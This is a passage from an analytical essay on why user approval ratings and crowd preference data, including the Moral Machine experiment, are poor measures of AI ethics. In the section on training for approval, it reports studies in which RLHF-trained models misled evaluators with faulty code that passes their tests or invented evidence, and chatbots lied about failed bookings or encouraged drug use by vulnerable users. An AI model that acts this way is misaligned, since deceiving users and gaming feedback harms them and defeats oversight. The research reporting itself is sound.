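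People who volunteer a rating may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of a chatbot's 1,000 users liked its reply and 300 disliked it. If 10% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the result is 70 thumbs up and 15 down, or 82% approval. If those percentages are swapped, approval appears to be 54%, though the true figure is 70% in both cases. Even a formal survey may mostly reach people who already like the product. In the survey of 758 people, 76% used chatbots at least a few times a week.

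### Inflated averages and blurred differences

Acquiescence on favourable items mostly raises every system's average by a similar amount. This matters a great deal when a study of one AI reports a mean of 4.8 and calls it favourable. It matters less when a study compares systems, because the increase largely cancels out, as a uniform demand effect does. It doesn't cancel out if one system's scores come from a low-quality panel and another's from a better one, or if the better system is already so near the top of the scale that its score has little room to rise.

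Careless answers instead make systems look more alike. If a fifth of participants click at random and average 4, a system that deserves a 6 gets 5.6 and one that deserves a 3 gets 3.2. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, and the good system's average falls. People also differ in how readily they agree and how often they use the ends of the scale, which makes small gaps harder to detect, though a larger random sample helps.

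Self-selection and social desirability can push an average either way, and a comparison doesn't remove them if the two systems attract different users.

The halo effect can inflate a system's score and hide its faults. Suppose people's ratings of honesty depend 60% on actual honesty and 40% on intelligence. A system with 3 for honesty and 6 for intelligence would get an honesty rating of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. A system with 5 for honesty and 3 for intelligence would get the same rating, 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, although it is two points more honest. Recruiting more participants would only make researchers more confident that the two systems are equally honest.

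## Do users approve of AI behaviour that harms them or others?

People are sometimes satisfied with advice that harms them or someone else. Even a rating that records a user's satisfaction perfectly can therefore be misleading about whether the AI behaved ethically, so better questionnaires can't fix everything that is wrong with ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this, looked for three risks in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic. A conversation can distort a user's beliefs, for instance when the chatbot agrees that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking them. It can distort value judgements when the user lets the chatbot decide who is a good person. It can also distort actions when the user hands over a personal decision, such as what to write to an ex-partner, and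 sends the chatbot's words unchanged.

The team measured the risk of distortion rather than distortion itself, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or ends up believing. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

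### What half a million ratings show

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up among the risky conversations with the share among all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Some users had taken up a conspiracy theory and acted on it by ending relationships or confronting the supposed plotters. Others had sent a message the chatbot drafted, then come back to say they regretted it instantly.

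| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted value judgements | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user's value judgements had become distorted | Well below average |
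| Signs that the user had taken distorted actions | Well below average |

This is probably because users rate what they know about at the time. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and someone who thinks a chatbot has just exposed a plot against them has reason to be grateful. Someone who sent the chatbot's message and lost a relationship has seen what the advice led to. An approval rating can therefore reflect consequences that the user has already noticed. A user who rates a draft as soon as it appears knows only whether it reads well.

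However, the last three rows are partly circular. The signs of distorted actions and judgements often included regret, and people who have just written that they regret taking advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The signs of false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user is more likely to make. The first three rows are better evidence because the risk grades didn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

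Those rows don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. If 85% of them approved of the risky conversations, compared with an average of 80%, a more careful answer might have won approval from 75% of them, or from 90%. The ratings also came from the minority who choose to rate, and each one applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked one part and disliked the risky part. People who confide in a chatbot at length may also like it more to begin with. However, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so more generous ratings for relationship advice than for computer code don't fully explain the result.

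The grading was also imprecise. More than 95% of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Claude could grade a conversation as moderate, and so include it in the comparison, when a person would call it mild. The grades also measured the risk of harm rather than actual harm, and someone who lets a chatbot write an awkward message to their sister may still be happy with it a year later. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

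The researchers conclude only that if users had found these risks obvious and unpleasant, the risky conversations should have received lower ratings than the rest, and that their ratings were not lower.

### Advice about a quarrel

Experiments can provide the comparison that the Claude data lack, because researchers can give similar people different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. It was published in *Science* in March 2026, after an October 2025 preprint that included two of the three experiments.

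In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the original poster to be in the wrong in all four. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

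The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable reply compared with the critical one. The trust scale runs from 0 to 7, and the others run from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
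| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair the relationship was the average score on three items, about apologising, acting to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault in that message, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

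The trust figures matter most for anyone who cites impression scores as evidence of ethics. Participants rated whether the adviser was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. If these scores measured ethical behaviour, they should have fallen when the adviser told people they were in the right about something the forum had condemned, but they rose modestly, by around half a point.

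Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair, about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. In the experiment that varied the stated author, telling people that a human had written the reply raised moral trust by 1.09 points. But the agreeable reply changed people's view of the dispute about as much when they thought an AI had written it, so their lower trust in the AI didn't protect them from its influence.

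Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one. They didn't include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. We therefore can't tell how much of each effect came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that told them so would have deserved a higher rating. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if we accept the forum's verdicts.

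Some people don't accept those verdicts as a standard. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, a blog post by Simanaitis (2026), quotes an exchange of letters that *Science* published in July 2026. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human baseline is perfect. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute, and got similar results with paid online workers.

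Meng's criticism applies mainly to another part of the paper, which compared 11 language models with people. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 disputes where the forum had not. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in another set of statements. Even if friends would have been as flattering, that wouldn't make the models' flattery good advice. These tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may perform differently.

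A later project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included the missing neutral chatbot, using a second model to remove affirming language from its replies. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call their choice the most objective.

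Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal matters with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot over three weeks. Those who used the agreeable one consistently rated the conversations as more helpful and felt better afterwards. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (an average of 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the team had planned the measure as exploratory. Still, someone who looked only at the conversation ratings would have missed this difference and concluded that the agreeable chatbot was better.

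In a further test with 1,099 people, they found that those who discussed a conflict once with the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This doesn't contradict the *Science* experiments, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise. But it limits what we can conclude from them, since some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. Users' preference for agreement is better supported than the claim that agreement damages their relationships.

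### The person who isn't in the conversation

Every quarrel in these experiments involved another person, who never rated the replies. If a man decides not to apologise to his friend after talking to a chatbot, part of the harm falls on the friend, but only the man rates the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, so users had less chance of noticing what the advice left out.

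Claude's conversations also often concerned absent people. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what someone else thought or felt, and the value judgements at risk were most often about people in the user's life. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, after hearing only one side. Some of those partners may have been abusive, and a frightened user may have needed to hear it. But if a description was unfair, the partner who could best correct it wasn't part of the conversation.

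Users' approval of harm to others is harder to fix than their failure to notice harm to themselves. A company could ask users for a second rating a month later, when some would have learned that the advice was bad. But if a landlord used a chatbot's invented legal threats to make a tenant leave, a second rating wouldn't help the tenant, since the landlord would probably be even more pleased by then.

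Suppose users approve of whatever benefits them, and a reply makes the user one unit better off and another person three units worse off. A million such replies would earn a million thumbs-up, but each would do more harm than good if the other person's interests count more than a third as much as the user's. Collecting more user ratings would not reveal this harm.

Most users care about other people, and many would give a low rating to a chatbot that suggested something cruel. Half of the participants who read the agreeable reply still apologised or admitted fault. So ratings can reflect the interests of absent people, but only as far as the user knows and cares about them. The users who care least are probably the most likely to ask for help in harming someone.

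Sharma and colleagues' data don't show how those users rate the help they get. The researchers screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they were studying whether chatbots disempower users and didn't think a chatbot should empower such people. Their data would probably not have included the landlord's letter.

### When approval becomes the target

Ratings can also change the system they are supposed to measure. When a developer trains a chatbot on human feedback, a preference model's score for each answer serves as the reward, and the chatbot becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers. It learns only from that reward, even if the developer intended something else.

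*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score an automatic stand-in for that person gives it. Training raises the score, and if people and the stand-in share a weakness, such as favouring confident arguments, it can also raise human approval without making the answers more correct.

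A simple model shows how much can go wrong when we choose systems by their ratings. Suppose

rating = ethics + appeal,

where appeal is everything else that makes people like a system. Across the available systems, ethics has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal a standard deviation of 2, so systems differ more in appeal. Call the correlation between the two ρ, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. The covariance of ethics with the rating is 1 + 2ρ, and the variance of the rating is 1 + 4 + 4ρ. Dividing the first by the second gives the amount by which expected ethics rises for each extra point of rating:

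(1 + 2ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

| Correlation between ethics and appeal | Change in expected ethics per rating point | Expected ethics of the top-rated of 100 systems, relative to the average system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +1.1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.9 |

If ethics and appeal are independent, choosing the top-rated system improves ethics, but inefficiently. The top-rated of 100 systems scores about 5.6 points above the mean on average, and only 1.1 of those points come from ethics. Choosing directly on ethics would gain 2.5. If the correlation between ethics and appeal is −0.5, the top system's entire expected lead comes from appeal, and its expected ethics is no better than that of a system picked at random. Below −0.5, the top-rated system is expected to be less ethical than a random one, and the gap grows with the number of systems to choose from.

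Nobody has measured the correlation between user approval and ethical behaviour across real AI systems, and it probably depends on what people ask about. Honesty barely reduces a chatbot's appeal when someone wants a recipe, but it may reduce it a lot when someone wants to hear that they were right to ignore their brother's calls. The experiments on quarrels suggest that the correlation could well be negative for such questions, but they compared only two or three styles of answer, which is too few to estimate how negative.

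Training an AI on user approval can be worse than using approval to choose among existing systems, because training creates new behaviour that earns approval. Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more money when they judged correctly. In one version of the question task, the model was trained using a preference model built from votes on a public chatbot leaderboard. This training raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

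Training raised approval of the programs by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in correctness. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests, and the other model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. Evaluators with more time would have caught more of these errors. But the study's evaluators were trying to find the truth and had a financial reason to do so, whereas an ordinary user who wants reassurance has less reason to check.

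In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot mostly stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip instead.

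In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made most users approve of sensible advice and a few approve of encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this.

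Average approval wouldn't reveal such behaviour either. Suppose 98% of users approve of a chatbot 80% of the time, and the other 2% approve of its sensible advice 40% of the time. Overall approval is 79.2%. If the chatbot then learns to tell the second group what they want to hear, and their approval rises to 90%, the company would see overall approval rise slightly, to 80.2%.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments, partly for ethical reasons, and decided in advance what the vulnerable ones would reward. The results therefore show what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users do. They also note that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater and can't adapt to their weaknesses.

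### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, something similar, though much milder, happened in a product people were using. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

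The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It had also made changes involving memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is the company's own account, and it didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

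Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their clicks, choices and usage with those of people on the old version. The results looked good, as did those of most of its automated tests. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

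Approval ratings were part of both the training and the testing. If training on clicks makes a chatbot better at earning them, a test that counts clicks will tend to show an improvement whether or not the advice got better. The expert testers' doubts were also impressions, but they were about how the model behaved rather than whether it pleased them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the problem and also helped reveal it. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the evidence from Claude that users give low ratings to harm they have noticed.

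In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when user tests look good. It also admitted that it had not made personal advice a main focus, although many people had started using ChatGPT for it.

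### What training does now

Few developers would now say they train models on approval alone. Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training had moved well beyond human feedback and often included artificial examples based on a written description of how the model should behave, though human feedback still had a central role. OpenAI's account lists several sources of reward, including whether answers are correct, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users. The effect of approval therefore depends on its weight relative to the other rewards, and companies don't usually publish those weights.

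A newer preference model may also rate answers differently from users. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give a risky reply, for example by asking it to confirm a doubtful claim, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to the last message in each. The team picked the answer the preference model scored highest, first from a few candidates and then from more. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, gives a quick idea of what training on the preference model would encourage. With more candidates, the winning answer depends more on the preference model's scores.

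Choosing from more candidates barely changed the share of risky answers. Given the thumbs data, we might have expected an increase, so the preference model's other training aims may have offset users' liking for such answers. But a model that is supposed to favour honest and harmless answers should have reduced the share. The result resembles the middle row of the selection table, in which choosing the top-rated option leaves expected ethics unchanged.

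The test used artificial conversations and one company's preference model, so other models might behave differently. Claude Opus 4.5 decided which answers were risky, and its grading was unreliable. The researchers found that it sometimes graded answers differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes treated the same advice as acceptable only because the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Random errors of the first kind would make a real trend look flatter.

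## What did the Moral Machine dispute show about counting moral preferences?

In June 2016 a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began adding up people's choices, as chatbot developers do, but about an openly moral question. Their website, the Moral Machine, shows a self-driving car that is about to crash and asks, "What should the self-driving car do?" Visitors pick one of two outcomes, and somebody dies in either case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

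Visitors to the Moral Machine said what a car should do, not whether they approved of a machine, so the results are neither approval ratings nor impression scores. But the task closely resembles choosing between two chatbot answers. In both, people compare two options that someone else has prepared, they can't reject both, and researchers add up the choices to get a number that others may treat as a moral standard. Critics asked the Moral Machine's questions again in other formats, and their findings show how much the results depended on the format.

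### How the experiment worked

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas on each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, and high or low social status. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

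Awad and colleagues separated these nine factors with conjoint analysis, a method that infers the weight of each feature from people's choices between options that combine several features. If a visitor saves a girl crossing legally instead of an old man jaywalking, that choice alone doesn't show whether age, gender or the law decided it. But across millions of dilemmas, young and old characters are equally likely to be jaywalking, so the effect of the law cancels out when researchers compare the two ages.

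The result for each factor is its average marginal component effect. This is the probability that visitors spare characters with one feature, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature. For age it was 0.49. One group always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine effects:

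| Preference | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 |
| High over low social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over large people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

These figures don't show how many people hold each preference. Suppose 49% of visitors always save the young, and the other 51% ignore age and so save the young half the time. The young then survive in 0.49 + 0.51/2 = 74.5% of the dilemmas, and the effect is 0.49, even though most visitors think age is irrelevant. The effect would be the same if every visitor saved the young about three times in four. Similarly, the gender effect could arise if 12% of visitors always saved women and the other 88% ignored gender.

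The averages also hide differences between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a group that included most of Latin America. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, in which case the average partly reflects the conditions people live in.

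The sample was self-selected: people came across a popular website and chose to play. Awad and colleagues thought it was probably close to the internet-connected population with an interest in driverless cars. Its size made the figures extremely precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age, but that precision applies only to people like the visitors. It is reassuring that the results held up when the team adjusted for demographic differences, and that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers. But adjusting for age or income can't correct for any bias that comes from players being more interested in moral dilemmas than other people.

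Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers and manufacturers to learn from the data what the public expects. They warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on society's preferences, and wrote that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. But they also looked forward to communities deciding what is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which would give such data a much larger role.

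### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine's format had created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and asked about one factor at a time. About half had to say which group cars should kill, while the rest could also say that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

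Of participants who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. When participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did. When they had to choose between children and elderly people, 96.1% saved the children, but when equal treatment was an option, only 22.2% did and 77.3% chose equal treatment.

The two gender results are compatible. Someone may think a car should ignore gender and still save the woman if they have to pick. When gender is the only difference, even a slight preference decides the answer, which may be why 87.7% is so much higher than the 56% of dilemmas in which Moral Machine visitors spared women. A forced choice shows which way people lean, but not whether they want anyone to act on that preference.

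Bigman and Gray made the same point with a thought experiment about race. If the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. In another of their studies, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

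Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They pointed out that equal treatment was the only option that didn't mention killing. Fewer people would have chosen an equally accurate description, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also thought asking directly about equality invites socially desirable answers and demand effects.

Bigman and Gray had already tested a less attractive wording on 843 Americans. In this version, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the eight questions. The new wording may not account for the whole drop, because the participants also came from a different online panel and none were British.

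Even the second wording leaves open who dies, because a car that ignores gender still has to hit someone. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore gave 102 people a specific rule as the third option. Depending on the question, the car would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between killing one kind of person and the other. All three rules ignore personal features.

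| Third option | Chose it for women and men | Chose it for young and old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who dies without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific rule that ignores personal features | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring gender was overwhelming in all three versions. Support for ignoring age depended on the wording, and most people wanted to save the young once they had to accept a specific rule. The last row comes from a small study, and the three groups of participants differed, so the size of the fall in support is uncertain. Acceptance also depended on which rule people saw. Across all the dilemmas, 76% accepted staying on course, 67% a random choice and 61% alternation. Someone who answers "treat them equally" may therefore reject a particular way of doing it.

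### What the sliders can show

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished slider data. After finishing the dilemmas, users who agreed to help the researchers saw nine sliders, one for each factor, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. More than 99% of them, 585,531 people, moved at least one slider. Their final positions clearly favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and the lawful. For gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, the most common position was the middle, which the team took as confirmation that these preferences were weak. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider.

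However, the software started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than in the middle. A user who had no opinion, or had lost interest, could leave a slider alone and so appear to confirm the original result. Only 190,862 people, about a third, moved the least-used slider. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that people may have been reluctant to contradict choices they had just made.

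The software also set the starting positions using very little information. A session included only two dilemmas designed to test gender. If the software had used only those two, a user who ignored gender would have had a 50% chance of saving the same gender both times, which would have started the slider away from the middle.

The team also reported results for only those users who had moved each slider, and called this a stronger test. This excludes people who left a slider alone out of indifference, but also anyone who wanted equality and found the slider already in the middle.

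It isn't clear what users thought the sliders meant. In their reply, Awad and colleagues describe them as a way to say how important a factor should be, but in the original paper, they describe users editing a summary of their own decisions to show the "self-perceived importance" of each factor in them. A user who had saved every child might leave the age slider near the young end because it accurately described their decisions, while believing that a car should ignore age.

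The sliders are therefore weak confirmation of the preferences users left unchanged, but good evidence of the ones they changed, such as status, because the preset positions should have made changes less likely. On age, the sliders agree with the small 2025 study, in which 58.8% wanted to save the young, so Awad and colleagues may well be right that this preference is not just a product of the forced choice.

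The two teams' remaining disagreement is mainly about age, which makes it narrower than their exchange suggests. In both teams' data, the most common explicit answer is that a car should ignore gender, fitness and status. Both teams also found substantial support for sparing people who obey the law, which 53.1% chose in Bigman and Gray's second study.

Both sides also acknowledge the limits of measurement. Awad and colleagues accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the results, and called for a variety of methods. Bigman and Gray wrote that every method has limitations and that the Moral Machine is still valuable for what it shows about forced choices. Before saying what the public wants, researchers need to check that the answer stays the same when the question format changes, which is a test of convergent validity.

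A developer who collects choices between chatbot answers has the same problem when both answers are bad. Adding an option such as "neither answer is acceptable" would show whether raters approved of either one. The wording of that option would affect how many people chose it, so the developer would have to test more than one wording.

Choices between two certain outcomes also don't measure how strongly people prefer one to the other. As PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* pointed out, visitors were told exactly who would die, which a real car often couldn't predict. An article in The Conversation gives the example of a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If saving the child is *w* times as important as saving the pensioner, the expected harms are 0.1*w* and 0.5, so the car should protect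 the child only if *w* is greater than 5. The Moral Machine measures how often people save the child when both deaths are certain, so its results can't be used to determine whether *w* is 1.1 or 50.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and found that 59% of the public really wants cars to save the young, that finding would not settle whether cars should do so.

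In 2017, a German government commission proposed ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, which agrees with the Moral Machine results, but Rule 9 conflicts with them by prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. This conflict doesn't show that the commission was wrong, because a ban on discrimination is supposed to protect people even when a majority would rather discriminate. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair illustrate the problem with a population that is 70% elderly and votes on whether cars should save the elderly or the young.

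In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) rejected all four steps of what he took to be the project's argument. In his account, researchers find out what the public prefers, tell buyers and manufacturers that cars programmed this way have the best solutions, treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers have permission to program cars to kill bystanders. He compared the method to settling whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would prefer. He also cited an 1884 English case in which shipwrecked sailors faced a murder charge for killing and eating a cabin boy to survive. If necessity didn't excuse them, he thought, a poll could hardly authorise a car to kill people who had never consented to the risk. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) reached a similar conclusion in their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

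Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that laws can change, and that a democratic legislature may consider public preferences as long as it respects constitutional rights. The sailors also acted in an emergency, whereas regulators can decide in advance how thousands of cars should behave. This is a good answer to the charge that surveys of moral opinion are useless, but it doesn't show that a survey can give anyone permission to kill, and Paulo and his co-authors don't claim that it can.

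In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques objected to the question the Moral Machine asks. Visitors decide what one car should do once, but a line of code applies to every car. As she put it, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." She imagined a supermarket car park full of cars that swerve around children and into the elderly, who would soon be unable to shop there. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road. A rule against sparing jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

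The car park example is exaggerated, because a car that can brake doesn't have to hit anyone, and crashes like those on the website are rare. But even rare crashes can unfairly burden one group if that group is always the one harmed. Jaques also thought the format encourages prejudice, since a visitor who sees only a fit man and a large woman has little else to base a decision on.

Bigman and Gray asked how cars in general should behave, which is a question about policy. People who had to choose whom to save still overwhelmingly chose women and children, so asking about policy didn't by itself make people impartial. Far more people gave impartial answers when the format allowed it.

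The experiment's defenders hold a more modest position than the one Harris attacked. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers who refuse to give children special status should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. To prepare for that, policymakers need to know public opinion, even if they decide against it. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experiment's designers, says it was not meant to settle what cars ought to do by polling. He sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists, but thinks citizens should also have a say, especially when the specialists disagree. Rule 9, for instance, left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and a government would find it useful to know that the public strongly favours this.

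This seems right, but predicting a backlash also requires the right measurement. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman cite a 2021 study by De Freitas and Cikara in which people were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular group, even when they didn't favour that group. A manufacturer that relied on the Moral Machine figures might program its cars to kill the elderly and be surprised by the outrage.

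### Scoring language models against the crowd

Researchers soon used the Moral Machine data for more than describing opinion. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) reports that Awad and two of his co-authors helped propose a voting-based system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions. Other researchers have used the results as a benchmark for moral algorithms. LaCroix objects that such a benchmark measures how closely a system agrees with average opinion, not how ethical it is.

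LaCroix considers the reply that if there are no objective moral facts, social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. He thinks his objection stands whether or not ethics has a standard beyond human judgement, because researchers present a fact about opinion as a fact about ethics. He also argues that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answers. That claim is too strong for the Moral Machine, since few people would struggle to choose between a child and a cat. But we can't use an easy case like that to determine which answer is right when the choice is between a child and a pensioner.

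The practice has continued with language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations and calculated the same nine effects for each. If *m* is a model's effect for a factor and *h* is the human effect, the model's distance from human preferences is

D = √(Σ(*m* − *h*)²),

where the sum covers all nine factors. Larger models tended to be closer to people. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, and models that reason at length before answering were closer than others of similar size. Takemoto describes this as an improvement in "moral judgment capabilities". In the limitations section, however, he says that the score refers to agreement with the average of mostly Western participants, not to a universal moral standard.

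The published human figures show how much this matters. Imagine a model that follows Rule 9, so that age, gender, fitness and status have no effect on its choices, and that matches people exactly on the other five factors. Its distance is

√(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.63.

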